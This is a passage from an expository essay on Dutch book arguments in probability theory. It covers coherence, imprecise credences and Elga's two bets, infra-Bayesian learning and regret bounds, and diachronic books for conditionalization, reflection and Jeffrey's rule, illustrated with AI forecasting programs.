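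This reading fits the trading program almost literally, since separate parts of its code produced the two forecasts. It is less convincing for other kinds of incoherence. Someone who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be 90% confident of it, which violates the second axiom, without having two opinions about anything. The reading also doesn't persuade people who reject the package principle, since they deny that buying two bets separately has to be worth the same as buying the pair.

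In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), Christensen objects that Armendt's reading wrongly locates the defect in the agent's preferences. Valuing a bet is a matter of preference, but it seems odd to say that a person who is more confident of P than of "P or Q" has defective preferences, since a being with no preferences could make the same mistake. Christensen proposes instead that credences "sanction" bets as fair. A credence of 2/3 justifies regarding a bet at 2 to 1 as fair, other things being equal, whether or not the agent wants to take it. If the odds sanctioned by a set of credences allow someone to construct a sure loss by pure reasoning, the odds are defective, and therefore so are the credences.

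Howson and Urbach had earlier offered a similar argument, which identified an agent's credences with the betting odds it regards as fair. A Dutch book then shows that those odds cannot all be fair, so the agent believes things that cannot all be true. Christensen replies that an agent may have a credence without forming any opinion about odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a credence can conflict with the agent's opinion about odds. Someone who knows that a sentence is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but not which, can be 50% confident of it while knowing that 50 cents is not a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true.

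Patrick Maher, who thinks the laws of probability need a different defense, made two criticisms of Christensen's version. First, the phrase "other things being equal" leaves room for the bad odds to arise because other things are not equal, in which case the credences may be blameless. Second, the argument seems to assume that credences which sanction two bets also sanction their sum, and Christensen cannot defend this assumption by appealing to additivity without begging the question. Christensen answered the first criticism in 2001 by introducing the simple agents, for whom other things are always equal. He replied to the second that his argument needs only a general intuition that beliefs should fit together, which people who have never considered the additive law can share.

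The Stanford Encyclopedia rejects this answer because credences sanction bets only in combination with preferences, so the combination might be to blame for a bad set of bets. Christensen treats the preferences as a way to diagnose a defect that exists without them. The trading program gives Christensen's view some support. If its designer removes the trading half, nothing resembling a preference remains, but the forecasting half still rates rain and no rain as each more likely than not, which is plainly a mistake. We can recognize this mistake without mentioning money, so the example also suggests that the betting argument illustrates the fault more than it proves it.

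### What counts as a guaranteed loss

Another objection concerns the word "guaranteed". Mahtani points out in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* that a guaranteed loss can mean a loss in every possible world, and that philosophers understand possible worlds in several ways. On a common view, George Orwell is Eric Blair in every possible world, because they are the same man. Someone who sells a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if Orwell was Blair therefore loses money in every possible world, though it isn't irrational not to know a pen name. We could instead count only the worlds where the agent has its actual credences, since the bookmaker uses those to choose the bets. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in P, but only 0.9 in the proposition that its credence in P is 0.5. It will sell a $1 ticket on that proposition for 90 cents, and it will have to pay out the dollar in all of these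 worlds.

Mahtani considers how a defender could respond to there being so many readings. If being exploitable on at least one reading made an agent irrational, almost everyone would be irrational, because one possible reading counts only the actual world, where any false belief can lose an agent money. Nobody would be irrational if an agent had to be exploitable on every reading. Giving "irrational" a separate sense for each reading would make the word meaningless. The remaining option is to choose one reading, but Mahtani argues that we would choose it because it picks out the agents we already consider irrational, so the argument could not persuade anyone who disagreed. Mahtani concludes that neither Dutch books nor the argument from accuracy can justify any principle of rationality.

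The opponents a system is likely to face give its designer a reason to choose one reading over another without begging the question. If outsiders can run their own copy of a program and look up its prices, they may have better information about its credences than it has, and the 10-cent loss on its opinion about itself is a real danger. If the program trades only with people who have no such access, the designer can ignore this loss. This reasoning supports a conclusion about security, but it does not answer Mahtani's objection to the claim about rationality.

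### Bookmakers who know more

Armendt keeps the usual condition that the bookmaker has no information about the world that the agent lacks, so a loss to someone better informed does not show that the agent's beliefs are defective.

Hájek argues that the condition on the bookmaker's knowledge is unnecessary if we define a Dutch book strictly, as a set of bets that loses the agent money in every outcome. A gambler who has bribed the goalkeeper has not made a Dutch book, because his bets would have lost him money if the match had gone otherwise. Someone who knows nothing about the program's prices but happens to sell it both 51-cent tickets has made one, because the program loses money whatever happens. Requiring the bookmaker to be ignorant is a way of excluding bets that don't meet the strict definition.

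This answer does not work for mathematics. A bet on a theorem pays in every possible world, so a bookmaker who has merely done a longer calculation than the agent can inflict a loss that passes Hájek's test. Bets on mathematics therefore still need a limit on what the bookmaker may know or compute.

An agent can also treat an offer to bet as evidence if it suspects that the other party knows more. Suppose a program sells tickets that pay $1 if they win, and has a credence of 0.5 that the home side will win a match. It believes that one customer in five knows the result and buys only the winning ticket, while the others choose at random between "home win" and "no home win". A customer asks for a home-win ticket. The probability that the home side wins and a customer asks for that ticket is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.3. The probability that the home side doesn't win and a customer asks for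 that ticket is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. After the request, the program's credence in a home win should be 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so it should charge at least 60 cents. By the same calculation, it should charge at least 60 cents for the other ticket. The two minimum prices add up to $1.20, yet the program's credences are coherent before and after any request.

Hájek notes that the price of a bet, its size or the act of placing it can be evidence in this way, and that one bet can affect the prospects of another. For example, he might be confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes a bet on her good mood worse. Considering only bets without such effects would not help, because an agent's only incoherent credences might be about propositions where betting has these effects, and then the remaining bets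 would contain no Dutch book.

A designer who wants to read a system's credences from its prices can remove much of this problem by choosing the test bets at random and telling the system so. In an open market, the system has no such assurance. If it ignored what an eager buyer might know, it would keep selling tickets too cheaply to customers who already knew the result.

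## Must an agent have a single price for every proposition?

The bookmakers in these arguments rely on the agent buying and selling a ticket at the same price. An agent with little evidence may not want to name a single price. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Probabilities of 18%, 54% and 91% that the next object will be toothpaste all seem arbitrary. Many philosophers think the right response to such evidence is an *imprecise credence*, which covers a range of numbers, such as 10% to 80%. Elga also uses bets to argue against this view.

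### Buying and selling prices

The statistician Peter Walley set out the standard theory of imprecise credences in 1991. In this theory, an agent has two prices for each $1 ticket. Its *lower price* is the most it will pay for the ticket, and its *upper price* is the least it will sell one for. It does not have to trade at any price in between.

Such prices can come from the set of probability distributions that the agent's evidence leaves open. If the agent trades only when no distribution in the set makes the trade unfavorable, its lower price for a ticket on a proposition is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives the proposition, and its upper price is the largest. In a survey of Walley's theory, Miranda treats such prices and closed convex sets of distributions as two representations of the same opinions. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of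 its members.

Suppose a rain ticket pays a dollar if it rains, and an agent buys these tickets at 30 cents and sells them at 70. Its prices for no-rain tickets are then also 30 and 70 cents. If a bookmaker sells the agent one of each, the agent pays 60 cents and collects a dollar. If the bookmaker buys one of each, the agent takes in $1.40 and pays out a dollar. No other combination of these trades guarantees the agent a loss, because at a 50% chance of rain it gains an average of 20 cents on every ticket it buys or sells. A set of trades that gains money on average can't lose money both when it rains and when it stays dry.

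Walley's first condition on such prices is that they *avoid sure loss*. *Improved Methods for Checking Avoiding Sure Loss* states it for bets in general. If bet fᵢ pays fᵢ(ω) in outcome ω and the agent's lower price for it is P(fᵢ), then for every finite list of bets and all stakes λᵢ ≥ 0,

max over ω of Σ λᵢ[fᵢ(ω) − P(fᵢ)] ≥ 0.

The condition requires that the agent at least break even in some outcome. Selling a ticket counts as buying the opposite bet. The only difference from the single-price case is that stakes cannot be negative, because the bookmaker can no longer reverse a bet at the same price. The condition holds exactly when at least one probability distribution fits all the prices. In an example from NC State University course slides (2022), an agent fails the condition by offering to sell four tickets for 20 cents each when exactly one must win. If it sells all four, it takes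 in 80 cents and pays out a dollar. No distribution fits these prices, since the four probabilities would add up to at most 80% instead of 100%.

Walley's second condition, *coherence*, is stronger and requires the prices to be the exact limits of the set of distributions that fit them. Suppose an agent will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket on a home win and 30 cents for one on a draw, but only 50 cents for one on "home win or draw". Nobody can make a book against it, because chances of 30%, 30% and 40% for a home win, a draw and an away win fit all three prices. But the agent is already willing to pay 60 cents for the two separate tickets, which together pay the same as the combined ticket, so coherence requires it to raise the third price to at least 60 cents. If the agent's buying and selling prices are always equal, both conditions reduce to the ordinary requirement that its credences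 fit a probability distribution.

The threat of a guaranteed loss therefore gives an agent no reason to settle on one price. An agent that paid nothing for any ticket and sold none for less than a dollar could never lose money, but it would also refuse every trade that put its money at risk.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's argument concerns a guaranteed gain that an imprecise agent may turn down. Let H be the proposition that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Someone offers the agent Bet A and then, immediately after it decides, Bet B. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

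For an agent with a single credence p in H, the expected gain is 15 − 25p dollars on Bet A and 25p − 10 dollars on Bet B. It takes A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, so it always takes at least one of them. Each bet amounts to paying $10 for a ticket worth $25 if it wins, or 40 cents on the dollar. The agent that pays at most 30 cents on the dollar for a ticket on rain, and the same for a ticket on no rain, can therefore refuse both bets and gain nothing, though taking both would have earned it $5 for certain.

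Elga says that no perfectly rational agent would do this if it knows in advance which bets it will be offered, will not change its mind about H in the meantime, and values every dollar equally. He admits he has no further argument for this premise. Isaac Levi, a leading defender of imprecise credences, had already rejected it, holding that the agent need not use the same distribution for both decisions.

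Most of Elga's paper examines rules that would stop the agent from refusing both bets. One rule has the agent bet as if its credence were the midpoint of its range. Someone with a range of 10% to 80% would then have to value a $100 ticket at exactly $45, which is odd if the evidence is too thin to fix a credence. Another rule has the agent narrow its range after each choice, so that refusing A makes it confident enough of rain to accept B. Under this rule, someone who puts on a rain poncho would also have to become more confident of rain, although choosing a coat is no evidence about the weather.

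Other rules look at the whole sequence of choices. One requires an agent that refuses A while planning to accept B to carry out that plan. Another permits each refusal but not the pair. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. If she has refused A, then accepting B will win her $15 or lose her $10, and refusing it will neither win nor lose her anything. These options and her beliefs about rain would be the same if nobody had offered her A, so Elga argues that rationality cannot require her to accept B in one case and allow her to refuse it in the other. Defenders of *resolute choice* reply that people who keep to their plans do better. This reply is stronger for a designer than for Sally, since a designer can have a program choose its responses to both bets at the start and then carry them out.

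Elga (2012) conceded in a correction, *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, that the *maximin* rule avoids the objection altogether. Under this rule, the agent rates each option by the lowest expected value that any distribution in its set gives it, and picks the option with the highest rating. Suppose the agent with a range of 30% to 70% looks ahead. If it refuses A, it will then refuse B, because B alone has a worst expected value of −$2.50, and it will end up with nothing. If it accepts A, it will then accept B, because A alone also has a worst expected value of −$2.50 and the two together pay $5 for certain. So it accepts A. The rule never treats identical choices differently, since the payoffs the agent faces when offered B depend on whether it already holds A.

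The correction adds that a maximin agent will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and offers the agent a 40-cent ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads and it rains, or if it lands tails and the day stays dry. Whatever the chance of rain, the ticket has a 50% chance of winning, so buying it gains 10 cents on average. But if the agent sees the coin first, the ticket becomes either a bet on rain or a bet on no rain. The agent will pay only 30 cents for either bet, so it refuses. It would therefore pay up to 10 cents to avoid seeing the coin before it decides.

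Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* also defends imprecise models against him. Elga's case depended on the claim that no rule for acting on imprecise credences is acceptable. He now accepts that maximin escapes his argument, so the remaining question is whether maximin's treatment of information is worse than having to invent a precise credence.

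### Hypotheses that leave something out

AI researchers have another reason to be interested in imprecise credences. A standard Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each assigning a probability to every possible observation. Its usual guarantees require the true hypothesis to be on the list, a condition called *realizability*. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain why this condition tends to fail when agents learn about each other. Suppose Alice and Bob are playing a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not itself belong to the class, so if Bob adopts such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false.

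In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For example, in an endless sequence of bits, the second bit of each pair might always copy the first, while the first bits follow no pattern the learner could find. No hypothesis on the learner's list describes the whole sequence, but the copying is easy to state. Kosoy represents it by the set of all probability distributions under which the copying is certain. An *incomplete model* is a convex set of probability distributions, such as this one. Another incomplete model describes a faulty sensor with three possible readings, which gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time. Each reading therefore has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is observing.

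Kosoy's method for learning such regularities is a betting argument. A forecaster announces a probability distribution over all future observations, and imaginary gamblers bet against it at the prices it implies. If the forecast is outside one of the convex sets, a plane separates the two, much as in de Finetti's geometrical proof, and determines a bet that is favorable under every distribution in the set. Kosoy assigns each incomplete model some gamblers who look for such bets. The forecaster knows the gamblers' strategies and chooses prices at which together they cannot profit, which a fixed-point theorem shows is always possible. So a gambler whose losses are bounded cannot make an unlimited profit. When an incomplete model is true, its gamblers would make an unlimited profit if the forecasts stayed away from it, so the forecasts must approach it.

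With probability 1, the forecasts converge to every true incomplete model on a countable list. This holds even if an adversary chooses the observations in response to the forecasts, as long as the observations fit the model. In the bits example, the forecaster becomes nearly certain that the next pair will match. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy does not analyze how much computation the method needs.

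This forecaster still has a single price for each proposition, including those about the first bit of each pair. But the copying model doesn't constrain the price for the first bit, so an agent that had to act on that price might be relying on an arbitrary number.

### Acting on the worst case

Kosoy and Alexander Appel extended incomplete models from forecasting to action in a research program called *infra-Bayesianism*. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020; Diffractor is Appel's pen name) represents each hypothesis as a set of possible environments. The agent uses the maximin rule to choose a policy, which is a plan for responding to every possible observation. It chooses as if an opponent called Murphy would see the policy and then pick the worst environment in the set.

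They also changed the rule for learning from observations, because the ordinary rule can make an agent abandon its earlier plan, as with the agent that wanted to avoid seeing the coin. Under their rule, an agent that sees heads still counts what its policy would have earned if the coin had landed tails. If rain is unlikely, buying the ticket after heads is a bad bet, but buying it after tails would have been a good one, and the two effects cancel. Always buying is worth 10 cents under every distribution, so the agent buys after heads and has no reason to avoid looking at the coin. The drawback is that its updated beliefs depend on the payoffs it cares about as well as on the evidence.

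Brittany Gelb's introductory series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, includes a betting argument against ordinary Bayesian agents. Omega, a powerful predictor, chooses one of two yes-or-no questions to ask an agent, which gives each question a 50% chance of "yes". The agent can bet on its answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong, or decline. A Bayesian agent that assumes its answer is unconnected to Omega's choice expects to gain 5 cents, so it bets. But Omega predicts the agent's answers and, whenever it can, asks a question the agent will get wrong. If the two questions are independent, the agent is right about both only a quarter of the time, so it loses 47.5 cents a round on average. An infra-Bayesian agent that allows for every possible link between its answers and Omega's choice declines, because any bet has a negative worst-case value.

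This is not a Dutch book in the strict sense, since the agent may win any given round and Omega knows more than the agent does. A Bayesian that suspected Omega's method would also decline, but the infra-Bayesian agent can protect itself without working out how Omega chooses.

The program's main guarantees concern *regret*, the amount by which an agent falls short of some standard. In Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, the standard is the best reward per round that an agent could be sure of, on average, if it knew the true model M but not how nature would behave within it. Over T rounds,

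regret = T × maxₐ min_μ E_μ[reward] − expected total reward,

where a ranges over actions and μ over the distributions that M allows after action a. For several classes of problems, they prove that regret grows roughly as √T, so the shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. The agent does not have to be timid in a friendly world. If several models are true, the guarantee holds for each, so the agent earns about as much as the most favorable of them promises. The standard is lower than the usual one, the best action in hindsight, which some problems of this type make impractically hard to meet.

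Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, but Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient one for a special case in which rewards and constraints are linear and the possible actions and outcomes each form a ball. Their learner keeps an ellipsoid that summarizes the average outcomes of its past actions. It picks the action with the best worst case, treating outcomes far outside the ellipsoid as less of a threat, and repeats that action until the average outcome strays too far from the ellipsoid. Then it enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Over T rounds, this happens only about log T times, and the learner loses roughly √T each time. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a bound of T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T. For a million rounds, this reduces the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. But small changes to the problem make it NP-hard.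 If the outcomes form a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, finding the best action is NP-hard even when the true model is known.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for small problems without changing states. In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chose between two arms of a slot machine, which paid 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agent had a prior probability for being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst. The median regrets for agents that always chose the arm they rated highest were:

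| Share of worlds that were risky | Infra-Bayesian | Bayesian, accurate prior | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the second row, the accurate prior is 1%, so the last two columns describe the same agent. Caution led to a regret of 39.6 there, equivalent to 99 pulls of the worse arm, because the arms differed by 0.4 a pull.

The large difference in the first row depends on an extreme prior. The reported regrets imply that each pull of the trapped arm added 9.6 to regret on average in a risky world, while each pull of the worse arm in a safe world added 0.4. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave a reward more often would therefore have avoided that arm if it had put the chance of a risky world above 4%.

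## Bets over time: how beliefs should change

A coherent agent can change its credence in rain from 0.9 on Monday evening to 0.1 on Tuesday morning, because the laws of probability apply to the credences at each time separately. A rule for learning is needed to connect them. The usual rule is *conditionalization*, under which an agent that learns E and nothing else should set its new credence in H equal to its old credence in H given E. That conditional credence is its old credence in "E and H" divided by its old credence in E. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), virtually all scientific applications of Bayesian decision theory depend on this rule. In the betting argument for conditionalization, the bookmaker can trade twice, once before the agent learns something and once after.

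### A book against a bad plan

Suppose the trading program has a credence of 0.5 that the barometer will fall overnight, and a credence of 0.6 in rain given that it falls. But its code will set its credence in rain to 0.5 if the barometer does fall.

In the evening, the bookmaker sells the program a conditional ticket for 60 cents. If the barometer falls, the ticket pays $1 for rain and nothing for a dry day. If the barometer doesn't fall, the program gets its 60 cents back. The price is fair by the program's credences. The chance of a fall followed by rain is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the possible $1 payout is worth 30 cents, and the even chance of a 60-cent refund is worth another 30.

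If the barometer falls, the conditional ticket becomes an ordinary rain ticket, which the program now values at 50 cents. The bookmaker buys it back at that price, so the program has lost 10 cents whether or not it rains. To guarantee a profit even if the barometer doesn't fall, he also sells the program a side ticket in the evening for 5 cents, which pays 10 cents if the barometer falls.

| Barometer | Conditional ticket | Side ticket | Total |
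|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Bought for $0.60, sold back for $0.50: −$0.10 | +$0.05 | −$0.05 |
| Does not fall | Refunded: $0 | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |

If the program instead planned to raise its credence above 0.6, the bookmaker would reverse both trades in the conditional ticket and leave the side ticket unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through such a case, with a loss of 2 cents. In general, the guaranteed loss is the credence in E times the gap between the planned credence in H and the old credence in H given E.

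The philosopher David Lewis explained in a 1997 introduction to his *Why conditionalize?* (2010) that he had thought this argument was well known, but could not find it in print and had to reconstruct it for a course handout in 1972. He showed the handout to Paul Teller, who published the argument with Lewis's permission. Brian Skyrms later proved the converse, that an agent which conditionalizes is safe from such a book. If the agent's morning prices equal its evening conditional credences, every morning and evening trade has an average gain of zero by its evening credences. The converse proof for bets made at one time then applies unchanged.

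### What the bookmaker must know about the evidence

The book works only if the bookmaker knows in the evening that the program will cut its price. If the price rose to 70 cents, he would have to buy the ticket back for 10 cents more than he sold it for. In *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, Gallow describes an agent that buys a ticket on a proposition for 60 cents, receives contrary evidence, and then buys a ticket on the opposite for 60 cents. It has spent $1.20 on tickets that will together pay $1, but it has done nothing wrong, since the evidence might have gone the other way. Gallow also notes that nobody can make this kind of book against an agent that picks its new credences at random. The argument for conditionalization therefore needs a further premise, that a rational agent has a settled way of responding to evidence.

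The argument also assumes that the agent learns its evidence with certainty and that the possible pieces of evidence form a *partition*, so that exactly one of them is true. "The barometer falls" and "the barometer doesn't fall" form a partition. Gallow mainly argues that if the possible pieces of evidence overlap, a bookmaker can make a book against an agent because it conditionalizes.

In one of his examples, a psychologist has put a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere in a room, and we can suppose the agent gives each possibility a credence of 1/3. The agent knows that it will learn either that the object is green or that it is a sphere, but not both. Learning "green" rules out the blue sphere, and learning "sphere" rules out the green cube, so either way the agent's credence in a green sphere rises to 1/2. The bookmaker can therefore buy a green-sphere ticket from the agent for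 33 cents beforehand and sell it back for 50 cents afterward, making about 17 cents whatever the agent learns.

One remedy is for the agent to conditionalize on having learned "green", rather than on the object's being green. Suppose that if the object is a green sphere, the agent is equally likely to learn either fact. The probability that the object is a green sphere and the agent learns "green" is then 1/6, and the probability that it is a green cube and the agent learns "green" is 1/3. On learning "green", the agent's credence in a green sphere should be (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3, the same as before, and the book fails. Gallow objects that this changes the example, because an agent may learn a fact without being able to tell that it has learned nothing else, and human perception may well be like this. A program that records every incoming message can usually avoid the problem, since exactly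 one of the possible records will be true, but it then needs credences about how the sender chooses what to send.

Gallow concludes that the argument conflicts with the rule it is supposed to support. Conditionalization depends only on the old credences and the evidence received, but whether a bookmaker can guarantee the agent a loss also depends on what else she might have learned. An agent who knew she would learn the object's color has to move to 1/2 on learning "green" to avoid exposure to a sure loss. An agent with the same credences who expected to learn either "green" or "sphere" is exposed to a sure loss if she always moves to 1/2.

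### Trusting one's future opinions

In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed the principle of *reflection*, which constrains an agent's credences without referring to evidence. In one version, an agent's credence today should equal the average of the credences it might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely it now thinks each one is. In an example from Zollman and Dorst's *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (2024), an agent thinks its credence in an event is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.2 tomorrow, so its credence today should be 0.4.

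Suppose instead that the program prices rain at 60 cents today but expects, on average, to price it at 50 cents tomorrow. The bookmaker sells it a rain ticket for 60 cents. He also pays it 50 cents for a certificate that will pay him tomorrow whatever the program's price for a rain ticket is then. The next day, he collects on the certificate and uses the money to buy back the rain ticket. Those two payments cancel, so the program has lost 10 cents whichever way its price moved. The bookmaker needed to know only the program's own prices, including its price for a bet on its future opinion.

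Zollman and Dorst examine an agent that will notice if a coin lands heads but will keep its credence in heads at 0.5 if the coin lands tails. Its credence is 0.5 today, but its expected credence tomorrow is 0.75. A bookmaker buys a heads ticket from the agent for 50 cents today and sells it back at tomorrow's price, which earns him 50 cents if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. With a side bet on the coin, he can guarantee a profit of 25 cents either way. A sensible agent would notice tomorrow that it was still uncertain and infer that the coin had landed tails. Zollman and Dorst argue that an agent which doesn't know its own credences could fail to make this inference, but not for long if it reliably posts those credences as prices, because it can learn its credences from its prices. If the link between its credences and its actions is unreliable, the failure may last, and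 it is unclear what would count as a fair betting test for such an agent.

In many cases, obeying reflection looks like a mistake. You may be 99% sure what you had for breakfast today and expect to be only 20% sure in a year. A bookmaker could sell you a ticket for 99 cents now and buy it back for 20 cents later, but this is no reason to doubt your memory today. Ulysses expected the Sirens to disturb his judgment, so he had no reason to adopt his future opinions early either. Van Fraassen (1995) answered such examples with a more general principle and an argument that did not rely on Dutch books. Spohn (2023) considers it well known that reflection holds only under restrictions.

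This is also a problem for conditionalization, because the arguments for the two principles are so similar. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani proposes a stricter test, under which a set of bets counts against an agent only if the agent would lose money under every interpretation of the claims involved. The books for the laws of probability pass this test, but the book for reflection fails it. Mahtani leaves open whether any book for conditionalization passes.

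Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, thinks that a foreseeable loss of confidence can be a fault. If you built an exact duplicate of yourself, with all your apparent memories, you might no longer be able to tell from your evidence which of the two you are, and so might become unsure whether you ever went to school. Someone could sell you a ticket for 90 cents before the duplication that pays out if you went to school, then buy it back afterward for 60. Schwarz argues that you should stay confident, since nothing forced you to give up a belief that you had good reason to hold. He calls most of his examples far-fetched, but people copy running programs all the time. The original program could remain sure of its history only by keeping a belief that its present evidence doesn't support, and a copy that followed the same policy would be wrong about its own history.

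### Two people and two versions

Christensen raised a more basic objection in 1991. Suppose a wife has a credence of 0.6 in rain and her husband 0.5. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 60 cents and buy an identical one from him for 50, so the couple are sure to lose 10 cents between them. We don't conclude that either belief is defective or that the couple must agree. The book against an agent whose opinions change has the same structure, with the agent's earlier and later selves in place of the couple, so it is unclear why a sure loss should show that the agent is irrational but not the couple.

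The parallel extends to the ordinary argument for the laws of probability. *Should we agree?* (2022) points out that someone who gives different credences to two logically equivalent propositions faces the same bets as two people who give different credences to one proposition. A defender of the ordinary argument must therefore also explain why one person's opinions at one time should fit together when two people's need not. The usual explanation is that an agent acts on all its present opinions at once. It does not act on today's and next year's opinions at once, so the explanation gives less support to rules for how beliefs should change.

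Successive versions of a trained model are in some ways more like the couple than like one person. Suppose the June version of a forecasting model prices a ticket at 60 cents, and the September version, trained on more data, prices it at 50. If both versions still trade, a customer can buy from the September version, sell to the June version, and keep 10 cents. On Christensen's view, this does not show that either version has a defective credence. But the company pays both versions' debts, so it loses the money, just as a couple with a joint account would. It therefore has a practical reason to withdraw the June version or make both quote the same price. If only one version trades at a time, a customer can plan a sure profit only by foreseeing how retraining will change the price. The company could remove that opportunity by making any foreseeable correction immediately.

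Christensen's comparison has less force when beliefs change within a single version of a model. If the weights are fixed, the same weights determine how likely the model rates H on the supposition that a document reports E and how likely it rates H after reading that report. A mismatch between these ratings is therefore a conflict within one system at one time. Researchers can check for a mismatch by asking the model for both ratings.

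### Evidence short of certainty

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey doubted that people learn anything with complete certainty. Someone who sees a cloth by candlelight may become 80% confident that it is green without being able to name any proposition that the glimpse made certain. Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If experience changes the credence in E to c, the new credence in H should be

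c × C(H given E) + (1 − c) × C(H given not-E),

where C stands for the old credences. Suppose the program watches the barometer through a dirty camera, and a blurred picture raises its credence in a fall from 0.5 to 0.8. If its credence in rain is 0.6 given a fall and 0.2 given no fall, then its credence in rain should rise from 0.4 to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. When c is 1, the rule reduces to conditionalization.

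The rule keeps the conditional credences fixed, a condition called *rigidity*. Skyrms defended the rule with a two-stage book, which Gallow describes. The program first sees the blurred picture. Later someone cleans the lens, and the program learns for certain whether the barometer fell. Suppose its code lowers its credence in rain, given that the barometer fell, from 0.6 to 0.5 whenever it sees a blurred picture. If it then conditionalizes on the clear picture, the bookmaker can make the same 5 cents as before. But the argument needs the second stage, so it doesn't explain what is wrong with an agent that breaks the rule and never finds out for certain. Gallow shows that overlapping evidence causes the same trouble here. If every possible experience would raise the agent's credence in one of two overlapping propositions, its credence that both are true may be guaranteed to rise.

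Jeffrey's rule can also give different results when an agent adopts the same new credences in a different order. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.4 that barometers A and B both fell, 0.4 that neither did, 0.1 that only A fell, and 0.1 that only B fell. If it changes its credence in B's fall to 0.6, and then its credence in A's fall to 0.6, the second change also raises its credence in B's fall to about 0.62. In the opposite order, it ends up with 0.6 for B and about 0.62 for A. The computer scientist Judea Pearl preferred to describe uncertain evidence by its strength instead of by the credence it leads to. If the evidence about each barometer favors a fall by 3 to 2, the agent multiplies the odds of each fall by 3/2 in turn, and both credences end up at about 0.66 in either order.

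A defender of conditionalization can reply that the program does learn something for certain, namely which pixels the camera sent. This is a good reply for many artificial systems. But conditionalizing on the pixels requires the program to have a credence in every possible picture, both given a fall and given no fall. A designer without such a model may still know how much weight to give the picture.

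Some philosophers reject rigidity as well. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that when we learn E, we may also change our view of what makes E true, and that we should then revise our credences conditional on E. For example, you might learn that Ann or Bob is at home by hearing a voice that sounds more like Ann's. This makes it more likely that Ann is at home, even given that one of them is. A strict Bayesian would say that you learned more than the fact that one of them is at home, and should conditionalize on everything you heard.

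### Changing one's mind without a plan

Jeffrey called his general position *radical probabilism*. It treats conditionalization as one of many legitimate forms of learning (Huttegger 2017, *Radical Probabilism*). The betting argument for conditionalization applies to changes that the agent and the bookmaker can foresee. If an agent rethinks old evidence and reaches a conclusion it could not have predicted, nobody could have set up the bets in advance. The same is true when a program changes its forecast because a long calculation has finished.

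If an agent of this kind can estimate its future credences, a bookmaker can still use the book for reflection to exploit any drift the agent expects. The agent also cannot safely raise a credence from zero, since the bookmaker can take a ticket from it for free while the credence is 0 and sell the ticket back for 10 cents if the credence rises to 0.1.

A bookmaker can also exploit an agent whose opinions never settle. Suppose the agent's price for a ticket keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. The bookmaker buys a ticket whenever the price is below 40 cents, waits until it is above 60, and sells the ticket back, which cancels the bet. He makes at least 20 cents on every upward swing and never has more than 40 cents at risk. Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader with this strategy to prove that the credences in their theory of logical induction converge.

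The bookmaker doesn't know when, or whether, the next swing will come. If the price stays low after he has bought a ticket, he may lose what he paid for it. He cannot guarantee a profit by any particular date, so this is not a Dutch book in the strict sense. The agent is exploitable in the wider sense that the bookmaker can gain without limit while risking only a limited loss. But an agent that cares more about money now than money later might not mind this if each swing took ten times as long as the last.

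An agent that conditionalizes regards every trade as fair by its own credences, so it must expect the bookmaker's profit to average zero. He makes at least 20 cents on each completed swing and loses at most 40 cents on a ticket he is left holding, so the agent must expect an average of no more than two completed swings. But this limit depends on the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong.

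### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

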